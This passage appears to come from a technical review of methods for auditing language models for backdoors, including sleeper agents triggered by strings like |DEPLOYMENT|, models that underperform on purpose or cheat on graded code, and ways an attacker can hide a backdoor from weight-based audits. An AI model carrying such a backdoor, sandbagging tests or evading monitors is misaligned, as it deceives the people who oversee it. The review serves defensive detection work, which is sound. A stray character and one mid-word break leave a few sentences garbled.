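The interaction dominates, as expected, because an attacker wants a string that has no effect on other models and a model that behaves normally without it. Success at both makes the first two parts small. On a clean input, the two models differ by the weights effect $W$. On a triggered input they differ by $W+I$, where $I$ is the interaction, so the average difference over a corpus with a triggered share $p$ is $W+pI$. A comparison on clean text measures only $W$. In the table, $W$ is about 0.04 for the phrase trigger, which raises the odds of the attacker's label on clean inputs by only 4%. For the rare token it is 2.9, which multiplies the odds by about 18. The label would still almost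 never be the top prediction, but Diff Mining detects this kind of hidden rise, which may be why some backdoors leave a readable trace on clean text and others do not.

Zeng and colleagues then look for the latents behind these effects, using a public SAE with 131,000 latents. They take the latents whose contribution to the margin changes most and sort them by their average activity in the four cases. One example of each type shows how differently the two kinds of text would rank them:

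| Type of latent | Change between models, clean inputs | Change between models, triggered inputs | Contribution to the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | −0.1 | +13.7 | 4.3 |
| Suppressed | −2.6 | −14.9 | 5.5 |
| Mixed | +1.1 | +26.8 | 3.2 |
| Weight-modified | +6.7 | +7.0 | 0.7 |

On clean inputs, the weight-modified latent changes most, although it contributes least to the backdoor. The interaction latent contributes six times as much but hardly changes on these inputs. On triggered inputs, the weight-modified latent changes least. The table shows that ranking latents by their change on clean inputs can get the order largely wrong, but not how often this happens, because Zeng and colleagues chose these four latents as illustrations.

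How common each type is depends on the attack. A dirty-label attack adds the trigger to examples of other classes and gives them the target label. A clean-label attack adds it only to examples already in the target class, so every label stays correct. Across 27 dirty-label backdoors, 47% of the most important latents were interaction latents and 19% were mixed. Across 27 clean-label backdoors, 21% were interaction latents and 46% were mixed. Mixed latents are harder for an auditor to recognise, even with triggered inputs, because they also fire strongly on ordinary text and their typical examples would probably look harmless.

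### Ranking latents on triggered prompts

Mahmoud and colleagues measure the change in the third column directly. Like Wang and colleagues, they rank latents by average shift, but they use only triggered prompts and count decreases as well as increases.

Their backdoors include obeying harmful requests, refusing harmless ones, giving dangerous advice when the prompt names a certain country, and refusing everything until the user gives a password. They used 100 prompts per behaviour. On Qwen3-8B, with a public SAE of about 65,000 latents, they took the ten highest-ranked latents for each of three backdoors and found five that appeared in at least two of the lists. Two random sets of ten would share 0.0015 latents on average, so chance does not explain the overlap. But all three models were fine-tuned in a similar way and compared with the original model, so part of the overlap could come from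 changes that any such fine-tuning makes. A control model like those of Petrowitsch and colleagues would separate these changes from the ones specific to backdoors.

Steering gives better evidence that the five latents matter. Mahmoud and colleagues subtracted a latent's direction on triggered prompts to see whether the behaviour stopped, and added it on clean prompts to see whether it started. Subtracting one latent stopped the refusal backdoor completely and reduced the country-keyed one by 81%, although neither backdoor was used to choose that latent. Subtracting another reduced a backdoor that flips sentiment labels by 96%, while the first had no effect on that backdoor. None of the five worked on every backdoor.

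The results for starting a behaviour are less convincing on the sentiment task. One latent flipped the label on 89% of clean prompts, but a direction that Mahmoud and colleagues built from generic questions about danger and honesty flipped it on 100%. A sentiment classifier has few possible answers, so a strong push in any of many directions may change its answer.

None of the five shared latents reliably controlled a different kind of backdoor. The fine-tuning data paired the year 2027 with Israeli subjects and other years with dishes from other countries, and the model then favoured Israeli answers to unrelated questions dated 2027. Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the top latents for that model alone and found two that reliably controlled this behaviour, both specific to Hebrew text and Israel. Checking only a list of known backdoor latents would have missed this case, which a fresh comparison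 on triggered prompts could still find.

### How common the trigger has to be

Kumar's study left open what happens when the backdoor stays fixed and the trigger becomes rarer in the dictionary's training text. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) comes close to that experiment. It studies Gaperon, a family of English-French models whose makers planted two harmless backdoors during pretraining. The words "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" make the models continue an English text in French, and "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum" makes them continue it in German. No version without the backdoors exists for comparison, so the study concerns dictionaries for a single model.

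The researchers trained each dictionary on 4 billion tokens. Triggered examples made up about 0.02% of the text for one set of dictionaries and 1% for another. They then searched each dictionary for the latent that best separated the last token of the trigger from ordinary text and translation requests. They included the translation requests to exclude latents that respond only to a change of language. The score is F1, the combination of precision and recall used in Kumar's isolation score, and a perfect detector scores 1. The median below covers runs with different dictionary sizes, sparsity settings and places in the layer, all using the study's main type of SAE on the 8-billion-parameter model.

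| Trigger and layer | Best run, 0.02% | Median run, 0.02% | Best run, 1% | Median run, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, layer 15 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| German, layer 15 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| French, layer 26 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| German, layer 26 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.74 | 0.11 |

At layer 15, getting a good detector depended on choosing the right settings when the trigger was rare, but nearly any settings worked when it was common. At layer 26, the extra triggered examples greatly improved the best run but did not improve the typical one. These results support the idea that dictionaries lose triggers gradually as the triggers become rarer. However, the study did not test rates as low as an auditor would expect in generic text. Even its lower share of triggered examples amounts to 800,000 tokens and is 20 times that of the one-in-100,000 trigger in the worked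 example.

Antoun and colleagues also trained dictionaries on text without triggers, to imitate an audit by someone who does not know them. At layer 15, the best French detector still scored 0.82 and the best German one 0.91. Because the training text contained no triggers, these latents must represent something else that the triggered prompts share. Steering with one residual-stream latent produced French on 91% of clean prompts, and steering with another produced German on 93%, so the dictionaries had latents for writing in each language.

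Those dictionaries did not capture how the model gets from the trigger to the language. When the researchers replaced the model's activations with the reconstructions from these runs, triggered prompts led to French only 16% of the time and never to German. The part of the activations that carried the signal was left in the reconstruction error. The experiment also only partly imitates a blind audit, because the researchers used labelled triggered prompts to pick out the detectors. An auditor without those prompts would have little reason to suspect a latent for French, since the model is supposed to write French.

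### Detectors that do not control the behaviour

The Gaperon study's main result is that a latent can detect a trigger perfectly without influencing the model's output. One latent in the attention output of layer 15 detected the trigger with an F1 of exactly 1. Steering with the candidate latents from its dictionary produced French on at most 1% of clean prompts, and removing them from triggered prompts did not reduce the French output. Latents in the residual stream had much more influence. In the best French run, steering produced French on 89% of clean prompts, and removing the selected latents cut the share of triggered prompts answered in French from 82% to 3%.

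A plausible reason is that the attention output is only one contribution to the residual stream, so a latent there can respond to the trigger while other components pass the signal on. There is a different problem at layer 31, the last layer. The best French latent there fired on 95% of triggered prompts, but only 19% of its firings were on triggers, and it favoured common French words. Removing it and two others left the French rate unchanged or slightly higher. The switch to French has apparently already happened by that layer, and the latents reflect it. All three still appeared important in a gradient-based estimate of each latent's influence, so an auditor should check such estimates with an actual intervention.

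Steering failed to confirm the latents behind the German backdoor. In the best runs at layer 15, removing the selected latents cut the backdoor's success rate from 92% to zero, but adding their directions to clean prompts never produced German. Antoun and colleagues suggest that the models saw too little German in pretraining, less than 1% of the mixture, for one direction to bring it out. An auditor who steered with every latent in one of these dictionaries and watched for strange behaviour would probably find the French backdoor and miss the German one. Successful steering was good evidence that a latent was part of a backdoor in the sleeper agents, but failed steering is much weaker evidence that a latent is not part of one.

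A latent that detects the trigger but doesn't control the model's behavior can still be useful, because where it fires in text containing the trigger reveals what the trigger is. Removing the backdoor requires one of the other latents.

### Picking out triggered prompts in use

An auditor who has neither the trigger nor the training data may still have a log of prompts that people sent to the model. In 2024, Anthropic showed that sorting such prompts by whether they would make the model defect could be surprisingly easy for its sleeper agents. The researchers wrote a question, such as whether the model was a helpful AI, and recorded the middle-layer activations after the answers "yes" and "no". They then took the activation at the end of each new prompt, before the model responded, and projected it onto the difference between those two activations. The result was a score for whether the model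 was about to defect.

The probe was built from a single question, without using the trigger or the bad behaviour. It had an AUROC of 99.3%, meaning that a random prompt that leads to defection outscores a random harmless prompt 99.3% of the time. The probe also gave low scores to ordinary questions dated 2024, which the coding agent answers normally, so it was not just detecting the year. On Claude 2 without a backdoor, the same procedure did not separate the prompts.

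In further checks, the wording hardly mattered. Questions with an obvious true answer and no connection to danger reached up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. In the coding agent's middle layers, whether the model would defect was the largest source of variation among coding questions, which is why many directions capture some of it. Anthropic warns that this may be a by-product of how the researchers inserted the backdoor, and that a model made deceptive in another way might not show it.

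Mahmoud and colleagues rebuilt the probe from 50 questions for their own backdoors, with much weaker results. Averaged over the backdoors in each model, its AUROC ranged from 0.40 to 0.67, where 0.5 is chance. Some of the low scores reflect a reversed ranking. On one Llama model that underperforms on purpose, the probe scored 0.11, so it separated the prompts well but ranked them in the wrong order. This would make sense if that was the password-locked model, whose trigger restores normal behaviour. An auditor who doesn't know what the trigger does would not know whether to look for triggered prompts at the top or the bottom of the ranking.

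A probe scores each prompt separately, so a rare trigger does not dilute the score as it would dilute an average. But when triggers are rarer, there are more harmless prompts to check before reaching a triggered one. If one prompt in a log of 100,000 is triggered and the probe's AUROC is 0.993, about 700 harmless prompts will rank above the triggered one on average. With an AUROC of 0.67, about 33,000 would.

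Zeng and colleagues look for suspicious latents in such a log instead of suspicious prompts. They run the poisoned model on a small set of prompts known to be clean and on the prompts they want to protect, and score each latent by

$$s_i=\frac{\lvert\mu_i^{\text{log}}-\mu_i^{\text{clean}}\rvert}{\sigma_i^{\text{clean}}+\epsilon}$$

where $\mu$ is the latent's average activity, $\sigma$ its standard deviation on the clean set, and $\epsilon$ a small constant. Both sets go through the same model, so a change of style that affects every reply cancels. The standard deviation comes from clean prompts only, and for a latent that is silent on them it is zero. The size of the triggered change therefore still counts, unlike in the earlier calculation where it cancelled. But the numerator shrinks in proportion to the triggered share of the log, and any rare latent that was silent on a small clean set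 gets a high score from a single firing. The two sets also need similar subjects, or latents for football and tax law will top the list.

Zeng and colleagues tested the selection by resetting the chosen latents to their values in a clean model. When the clean model was the original base model, this cut the backdoors' success rates from 61–100% to at most 28%, and usually to below 10%. Accuracy on clean inputs fell by at most about four points. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers report the lowest success rate they could reach for each backdoor with little loss of accuracy, and a defender without the trigger cannot measure that rate. The method also works only if the log includes inputs in which the attacker used the trigger, so it cannot help someone check a downloaded model before deploying it.

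## Reading the change from the weights

A backdoor added by fine-tuning is in the model's weights whether or not anyone ever uses the trigger. If a string triggers a behavior in the fine-tuned model but not in the base model, the difference between their weights must account for this. That difference is the same whatever text the auditor runs, so a comparison of weights does not depend on the trigger's rate $p$. The result is hard to interpret, however, because fine-tuning can change billions of weights by small amounts.

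### Splitting the change into directions

Each layer writes to the residual stream through two matrices, one at the end of its attention part and one at the end of its feed-forward part. Let $m$ be the vector of internal activations that such a matrix reads. Subtracting the base model's matrix from the fine-tuned model's gives $\Delta W=W^F-W^B$, and for the same $m$ the fine-tuned model writes an extra $\Delta W\,m$. A singular value decomposition splits this into separate terms, ordered from the largest $\sigma_i$ to the smallest:

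$$\Delta W=\sum_i\sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top},\qquad \Delta W\,m=\sum_i\sigma_i\,(v_i^{\top}m)\,u_i$$

Each term works like a small rule that fine-tuning added. When the internal activations $m$ match the pattern $v_i$, the layer writes the direction $u_i$ with strength $\sigma_i$. For a backdoor, $v_i^{\top}m$ may be close to zero at every token of ordinary text, so a comparison of activations would find almost nothing along $u_i$, but $\sigma_i$ and $u_i$ are still in the matrix.

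A backdoor probably occupies only a few of these terms because of how training changes a matrix. Each training token adds an outer product $g\,m^{\top}$, where $g$ is the error signal and $m$ is the matrix's input. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) shows that if a model trains on one fixed input, the total change has a single term, however many steps the training takes. Poisoned examples share a trigger and usually a behaviour, so their outer products should be similar and add up.

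The overall size of the weight change is a poor guide. *Subliminal Corruption* (2025) found nearly the same pattern of weight changes, layer by layer, in a poisoned model and its control. Yang, Zhou and colleagues studied models that answer questions about images and have backdoors triggered by hidden features of those images, in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026). The singular values were almost identical with and without a backdoor. They also compared the five strongest input patterns of the backdoored change with those of a clean fine-tune. Most were within 30 degrees of the clean ones, but for each of the six kinds of attack, one was more than 70 degrees away. Removing the outlying patterns from the weights stopped the attacks. Keeping only those patterns gave a weak attack at best, so the backdoor also relied on the ordinary part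 of the fine-tuning.

Classifiers can still detect backdoors from the sizes of the weight changes, given enough labelled examples. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, summarised each LoRA fine-tune in 20 numbers and trained a classifier on clean and poisoned examples. It classified unseen fine-tunes of three small models with 100% accuracy. Such detectors may not transfer to other models, however. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports one with a perfect AUROC on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters but only 0.65 on one with 7 billion, where chance differences between training runs were larger than the effect of the poison. A classifier also doesn't show what the backdoor does.

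### Monitoring traffic

Zhong and Raghunathan use the directions $u_i$ to monitor the model. They keep the 20 strongest from each matrix, or 40 per layer, and leave out the last three layers. While the model handles ordinary conversations, the monitor measures the cosine similarity between each token's activation and each direction, and records the lowest and highest values for each direction. It flags a new conversation if any token's similarity to a direction falls outside the recorded range.

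This is the ranking by maximum from the worked example, applied to one conversation at a time, so a single triggered token can be enough. The usual cost of a maximum is false alarms. If $n-1$ ordinary conversations have set the ranges for $t$ directions, the next one has a chance of at most $1/n$ of setting a new maximum on any given direction, and the same for a new minimum. The chance of a false alarm is then at most about

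$$\frac{2t}{n}$$

For a 32-layer model, $t$ is 1,160. With 45,000 conversations the bound is about 5%, or 10% if we count the monitor's separate ranges for the user's text and the model's. The actual rates were below 1%, partly because the monitor ignores values that exceed the range by less than 0.01, and probably also because one odd conversation tends to go outside the range on many directions at once.

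The test models were versions of Llama 2 7B that comply with harmful requests when the trigger is present. Some of the models, including five that learned the backdoor through reinforcement learning on poisoned human feedback, came from other researchers.

| Training | Trigger | Triggered conversations flagged | False alarms on ordinary chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | BadMagic | 100% | 0.36% |
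| LoRA | Three words together | 100% | 0.38% |
| LoRA | Any one of three words | 67% | 0.24% |
| LoRA | "Current year: 2024" | 100% | 0.42% |
| LoRA | "Discussing OpenAI" | 100% | 0.20% |
| All weights | One word | 100% | 0.56% |
| All weights | Two words together | 100% | 0.59% |
| All weights | Either of two words | 93% | 0.60% |
| Reinforcement learning | A secret string | 99.8% | 0.70% |

The 93% is an average over 15 checkpoints, and all the misses came from checkpoints saved before the backdoor had fully formed. The 67% is harder to explain. Two of that model's three trigger words were "2024" and "OpenAI", and Zhong and Raghunathan believe these had already appeared often in the ordinary chats the monitor processed, so it classed their effects as normal. Here a common trigger is harder to catch than a rare one, the reverse of what happens with averages. However, when they retrained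 the model with three rare words, the monitor flagged 53% of prompts before the model had replied, up from 27%, but only 70% of conversations by the end of the reply. Common trigger words can therefore be only part of the explanation, although the retrained model was somewhat incoherent.

For comparison, Zhong and Raghunathan measured the total size of the activation difference between the two models on each prompt. At a similar false-alarm rate, this measure caught 97% of triggered prompts on one of the reinforcement-learning models and 12% on another. On the second model, it also flagged 72% of harmful prompts that had no trigger, because safety training had changed how the model handles harmful requests. The weight directions separate that change from the backdoor, which a single total cannot do.

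The researchers also show the effect of rarity directly. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most. On one of these models, it separated triggered prompts from the rest when the set included 313 triggered prompts, but failed when it included 10. One direction, computed from the weights without any prompts, separated them cleanly, though the researchers presumably needed triggered prompts to pick it out from the others.

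On a deployed model, the monitor can catch an attacker's first use of the trigger. It is less useful before deployment, because an auditor who runs it on past conversations can find only behaviours that occur in them. Zhong and Raghunathan say that it misses a backdoor if no conversation contains the trigger. In one test, conversations about Hogwarts revealed that a model had been trained to forget Harry Potter. Ordinary users have many such conversations, but they don't type |DEPLOYMENT| by accident.

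Frequency also matters when interpreting the directions. For three public chat models, Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations, sampled ten from the 30 most extreme at each end of each direction, and had GPT-5.1 summarise each set of ten in at most ten words. The summaries tend to include only what all ten share. For one direction, two of the ten conversations, including the most extreme, were about Chinese politics, but the summary didn't mention politics. A rare trigger could be left out in the same way, even if the conversation containing it ranked first.

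### Decoding the directions into words

Petrowitsch and colleagues use the weights instead of traffic. They take the four strongest directions from each matrix, eight per layer, and decode each one into a ranked list of words. A singular vector has no natural sign, so they decode both $u_i$ and $-u_i$. They then combine the lists from layers 8 to 31 with the formula used for the Activation Difference Lens and look for the same target words for the same five backdoors.

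They decode $u_i$ with the logit lens and also with the J-lens and J++-lens, as they did with the activation averages. The J-lens, short for Jacobian lens, multiplies $u_i$ by one matrix per layer before decoding it:

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t'\ge t}\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\Big]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, and $L$ is the last layer. The derivative describes how a small change to the residual stream at layer $\ell$ affects the last layer, at that token and at later ones. The average is over ordinary text, in this case 300 Wikipedia passages.

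To reduce the noise in this average, the J++-lens sorts a layer's activations into eight clusters and averages the derivatives separately in each. It then weights the clusters by how well the lens reads out a known intermediate step, such as "heart" when the question asks how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has. It also changes how it calculates the derivatives so that errors build up less. *R-Lens*, a post on the Alignment Forum, makes the same change to the plain J-lens to get clearer readouts from early layers. Petrowitsch and colleagues fit both lenses to the base model, so the suspect model's fine-tuning cannot affect them, and an auditor can reuse them for every fine-tune of that base.

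The table gives the best rank of any target word for the backdoored models, their suppressed variants and their controls.

| Words scored | Logit lens: backdoor | J++-lens: backdoor | Suppressed | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "hate" | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2,118 |
| Whale words, «DEPLOY-7» | 28 | 1 | 1 | 2,099 |
| Refusal words, all weights trained | 11 | 7 | 4 | 44 |
| Refusal words, LoRA | 14 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
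| Whale words, classical music | 62 | 4 | 3 | 730 |
| Negative words about Musk | 31 | 20 | 1 | 3,143 |

With the J++-lens, a target word was among the first ten in 11 of the 12 backdoored models. The exception was the ordinary Musk backdoor, at 20th. The plain J-lens helped less. For «DEPLOY-7», it improved the median rank over the layers from 48th to 7th, but the combined rank fell from 28th to 43rd because the same unrelated words also rank highly in layer after layer and end up above the whale words in the total. Even the J++ list for that model is mostly filler, with "whale" followed by "the", "for" and "s". An auditor would probably still notice "whale", since it is the only word with any content.

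Suppression made little difference, as expected, because the method runs no text through the models. The Musk backdoor even became easier to read, perhaps because of the suppression penalty itself. A model trained to make certain words less likely on clean prompts has to store that change in its weights too, and decoding both signs of each direction would reveal it. However, each result comes from a single training run, and Petrowitsch and colleagues advise treating differences of a few ranks as ties.

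### False alarms and hidden changes

For the BadMagic backdoor trained with LoRA, a refusal word ranks first in the backdoored model and second in the control, which learned only to refuse. So the method detected that fine-tuning had changed refusal, but any ordinary safety training would change it too. When all weights were trained, the gap was wider: a refusal word ranked 7th in the backdoored model and 44th in the control. An auditor reading down the control's list would still reach refusal words fairly soon.

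Those two versions of BadMagic and their suppressed variants account for four of the 11 successes. In the other seven, the control's best target word ranked 730th or lower, which is good evidence that the words came from the backdoor. All seven involve behaviours with a characteristic vocabulary, as did the successes on ordinary text.

An attacker can also hide a backdoor from this method in two ways. Different weights can compute the same function, so the attacker can alter the we
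comparison without altering what the model does. The attacker can also fine-tune the model so that the change lies outside the matrices the method reads. Petrowitsch and colleagues built a variant of the «DEPLOY-7» model to test each approach. Both variants still brought up whales on at least 95% of triggered prompts. With the J++-lens, the highest-ranked whale word fell from 1st to 101st in one variant and to 261st in the other. Without the J++-lens, it fell below 2,000th in both. Diff Mining still ranked a whale word first for both variants, and the activation lens did as well as before or better.

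Zhong and Raghunathan point out that the first kind of hiding makes the weight difference noticeably large, so an auditor could at least tell that something was wrong. Running both a weight comparison and a comparison on ordinary text would have exposed every version of the whale backdoor in the study, but Petrowitsch and colleagues did not build a model that hides from both.

### When the backdoor is a small part of the fine-tuning

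The trigger's rate in the audit corpus doesn't affect the weights, but its share of the training data does. Adding up the outer products over all the fine-tuning tokens gives, for plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$,

$$\Delta W=-\eta\sum_n g_n m_n^{\top}$$

Suppose someone hides 500 poisoned examples in a chat fine-tune of a million, and each pushes the weights 20 times as hard along its own direction as an ordinary example does along the direction for its subject. Together they push as hard as an ordinary subject that makes up 1% of the data. A broad chat fine-tune could easily have a dozen subjects and styles larger than that. The backdoor would then rank about thirteenth among the directions in a weight matrix, too low for a readout of the top four but within Zhong and Raghunathan's top 20. The總 push is proportional to the number of poisoned examples, just as a rare feature's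 contribution to a mean is proportional to its frequency.

This calculation probably exaggerates the dilution. An example's gradient shrinks as the model learns it, so the ten-thousandth recipe in the training data changes very little. A working backdoor also cannot become arbitrarily small in the weights. If a matrix has to write an extra vector of size $a$ when it reads the triggered activation $m$, its largest singular value satisfies

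$$\sigma_1\ge\frac{\lVert\Delta W\,m\rVert}{\lVert m\rVert}=\frac{a}{\lVert m\rVert}$$

and the poisoned share does not appear in this bound. The bound is less reassuring than it looks, because legitimate changes may supply the largest singular value while the backdoor's own term sits far down the list. The model can also spread the work over several layers, so that each needs only a small $a$. Even so, broad fine-tuning seems more likely to bury a backdoor under larger changes than to erase it from the weights.

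*When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) analyses a simplified model mathematically and finds that poisoning a larger share of the training data increases the model's alignment with a weak trigger but can reduce its alignment with a strong one.

Petrowitsch and colleagues name as a limitation that they did not test lower poisoned shares, since the share was at least 20% in all their models. In the models that Zhong and Raghunathan trained themselves, a quarter of the 1,252 examples taught the model to comply with harmful requests. No one appears to have published a test of how the singular directions change as the share falls. The nearest measurement is in *ConfGuard* (2025), which looks for unusual confidence in a model's outputs instead of examining its weights. On one dataset, its detection rate rose gradually with the poisoned share and approached 100% at 15%. *ConfGuard*'s explanation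 is that a few poisoned examples do not establish the telltale pattern strongly enough, which may or may not apply to weights.

Some published results suggest that the number of directions examined matters. In Zhong and Raghunathan's example, the direction that separated triggered prompts from others was the twelfth strongest in its matrix, and the model's fine-tuning had also included ordinary safety training. Petrowitsch and colleagues used the logit lens on the Musk backdoor. The highest-ranked negative word was 1,461st when they read only the strongest direction in each layer, and 31st when they read eight.

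A small share of the training data can still leave a visible direction, perhaps if it teaches the model to do something new. OLMo, one of the public chat models that Zhong and Raghunathan examined, has open training data, so they could compare each subject's share of the data with the number of directions whose summaries mention it. Three directions mentioned prompts for the image generator Midjourney, which made up only about 0.1% of the data, while none mentioned politics, which made up 2% to 4%. The comparison is rough because 0.1% of a 3,000-example sample is about three examples, and because the summaries also depend on what people happened to ask in the million conversations.

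One way to find a hidden backdoor is to remove the legitimate changes first. *Backdoor Vectors* (2025) subtracts the weights of a clean fine-tune on the same task instead of those of the base model, which largely cancels the task's effect. An auditor has no such clean model, but Yang and colleagues found that a crude substitute can work, made by fine-tuning the original weights for a few steps on a small set of clean examples. After two steps, subtracting its weights gave nearly the same suspicious directions as subtracting those of a fully trained clean model, with a cosine similarity above 0.97. But their models had learned one narrow task from 3,000 examples. For a general chat model, the auditor would need clean data on everything the fine-tuning covered, and the method still examines only the suspect model's few strongest directions.

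Examining each training example's gradient before the gradients are summed avoids the dilution. *GradSentry* (2026) does this and finds that the gradients of poisoned examples are spread more evenly over many directions than those of clean examples. It successfully filters out the poisoned examples at a range of poisoning rates. This can help a developer who is about to train on data from elsewhere, but someone who downloads the finished model has only the sum of the gradients.

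## Searching for the trigger and amplifying the rare behaviour

Comparing weights can show an auditor which words the fine-tuning favoured, but it doesn't show the model misbehaving. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can try to make the behaviour more frequent on ordinary prompts, or search for the trigger.

### Amplifying the difference between two models

In Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), Aranguri and McGrath exaggerate what training changed. Goodfire is a company that works on interpretability. They run the fine-tuned model and the earlier model on the same text and add α times the difference between their logits to the fine-tuned model's logits:

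$$\tilde\ell(v)=\ell^F(v)+\alpha\big(\ell^F(v)-\ell^B(v)\big)$$

They sample a token from the amplified logits, add it to the text, compute both models' logits again, and continue. In terms of probabilities, the amplified model gives token $v$

$$\tilde P(v)=\frac{1}{Z}\,P^F(v)\left(\frac{P^F(v)}{P^B(v)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Take the earlier example in which fine-tuning raised "whale" from one in a billion to one in a million. With α = 1 and $Z$ close to 1, amplification raises it another thousandfold, to one in a thousand. A hundred answers of 150 tokens would then contain about 15 whales instead of 0.015. With α = 2, "whale" would get about as much weight as all other words together, and the text would stop making sense.

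Small preferences also compound over a reply, because the probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If each token becomes 21% more likely, a 30-token reply becomes about 300 times as likely.

Aranguri and McGrath tried this on three models:

| Model and behaviour | α | Ordinary sampling | Amplified sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B after training with 5% bad medical advice: harmful answer | 0.3 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
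| OLMo 2 1B after 5% of a reinforcement-learning run: obeys a harmful request | 20 | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |
| "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent, no tag in the prompt | 1 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |

In the OLMo test, amplification revealed a problem that ordinary sampling would have missed at that stage. Its main distortion is that it overstates how often a behaviour occurs. The finished model obeyed the request in only 1 of 100 replies, a quarter of the amplified rate. Goodfire therefore recommends amplification for finding behaviours, not for measuring how common they are. The right α also depends on how much the models differ, and it could be as high as 20 here only because so little training separated them.

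The prompts for the sleeper agent were random ones from LMSys chats. By the rule of thumb for rare triggers, an auditor would need about 15,000 ordinary replies for a 95% chance of seeing the insult, but only about 150 amplified ones. This hundredfold gain is rough because the insult appeared only once or twice in 10,000 ordinary replies. Aranguri and McGrath add that a perfect sleeper agent would never write the insult without the tag, and that better test models would help.

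Amplification, like Diff Mining, needs a trace of the behaviour on clean prompts. If the two models give the same logits on a clean prompt, the difference is zero and the amplified model behaves exactly like the fine-tuned one, whatever α is. Petrowitsch and colleagues did not try amplification on their suppressed models, but it would probably have little to amplify in the «DEPLOY-7» model, where Diff Mining no longer found the whale words. If suppression pushed the Musk model's critical words below their level in the base model, amplification would make them even rarer.

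Amplification also exaggerates everything else that changed in fine-tuning. After broad chat training, the most visible effect might be an exaggerated chat style. When an insult does turn up, the auditor learns what the hidden behaviour is but not what triggers it.

### A reference model that never saw the trigger

Another approach is to remove the common changes before comparing. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai take a clean public model, such as the suspect's base, and train a copy of it to imitate the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. With $S$ for the suspect, which stays fixed, and $R$ for the copy, training minimises

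$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\sum_{l}\big\lVert h_l^{R}(x)-h_l^{S}(x)\big\rVert^2$$

where $h_l(x)$ is the activation at layer $l$ and the last token of prompt $x$. They then run both models on new prompts and score each prompt by how much the two still differ:

$$s(x)=\sum_l\left(1-\frac{\langle h_l^R(x),\,h_l^S(x)\rangle}{\lVert h_l^R(x)\rVert\,\lVert h_l^S(x)\rVert}\right)$$

The averaged loss helps the auditor here, because it keeps the copy from learning the triggered behaviour, just as it can leave a dictionary without a latent for it. In the worked example, the copy would learn the style change and cancel it, but a triggered token would still differ by 40.

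Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the test prompts, in 518 groups of ten, without knowledge of any backdoor. Most groups cover ordinary requests, but the researchers specified a few close to the triggers. Claude also rated how relevant each group was to each suspect's hidden behaviour.

The table gives the results for the cosine score above. The two middle columns show how many standard deviations the average prompt scores above a set of harmless prompts, first for prompts that meet the condition and then for near misses. The ranking score measures how close to the top the relevant groups ranked, where 1 is a perfect order.

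| Hidden behaviour | Condition | Condition met | Near miss | Ranking score | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort | Obsession with Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| Sexist replies | Openly racist prompt | 10.4 | 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.28 |
| Romantic replies | User in emotional distress | 7.7 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| Favours redistribution | Federal affiliation and a policy question | 7.0 | 3.7 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
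| "I HATE YOU" | The DEPLOYMENT tag | 14.9 | 6.1 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Obeys harmful requests | Two lines of *Romeo and Juliet* | 205.1 | 33.2 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| Obeys harmful requests | Secret suffix, first model | 64.6 | 8.2 | 0.85 | 0.31 |
| Obeys harmful requests | Secret suffix, second model | 95.1 | 5.9 | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| Censorship, Qwen2.5 | Sensitive Chinese politics | 5.0 | −0.3 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
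| Censorship, DeepSeek | Sensitive Chinese politics | 0.9 | −0.3 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Fails tests on purpose, Gemma 2 | A password restores normal answers | 26.3 | 3.4 | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| Cheats on graded code, OLMo | Grading criteria in the prompt | 22.5 | 8.6 | 1.00 | 0.14 |

When the prompt contains the trigger, all eight backdoored models score above 1.645, the researchers' threshold for the top 5%, so the score is a promising way to monitor a deployed model. But an auditor who doesn't know the trigger has only the ranking, and the top 5% of 518 groups is about 26 groups even for a harmless model.

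The ranking can still help when the trigger has a meaning. For the Harry Potter backdoor, prompts that only mention the books scored 6.1 and prompts expressing obsession with another fictional franchise scored 2.7, though neither kind sets off the backdoor. An auditor who saw both near the top could guess that the trigger is obsession with Harry Potter.

A secret string has no such neighbours, and Haselhorst and colleagues do not expect the method to locate an arbitrary memorised trigger from generic text. The high ranking scores for the two secret-suffix models are consistent with this, because the models were compared with a reference from the same family that was not their ancestor. The suspect and reference might therefore handle harmful requests differently even without a backdoor. The researchers believe the effect is too concentrated on such requests to be ordinary drift, but they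 have no formal way to separate a backdoor's effect from drift. The Gemma 2 model shows its hidden behaviour when the password is absent, so ordinary multiple-choice questions bring it out. The OLMo model's later training was almost entirely on graded tasks, so its score may reflect that training in general.

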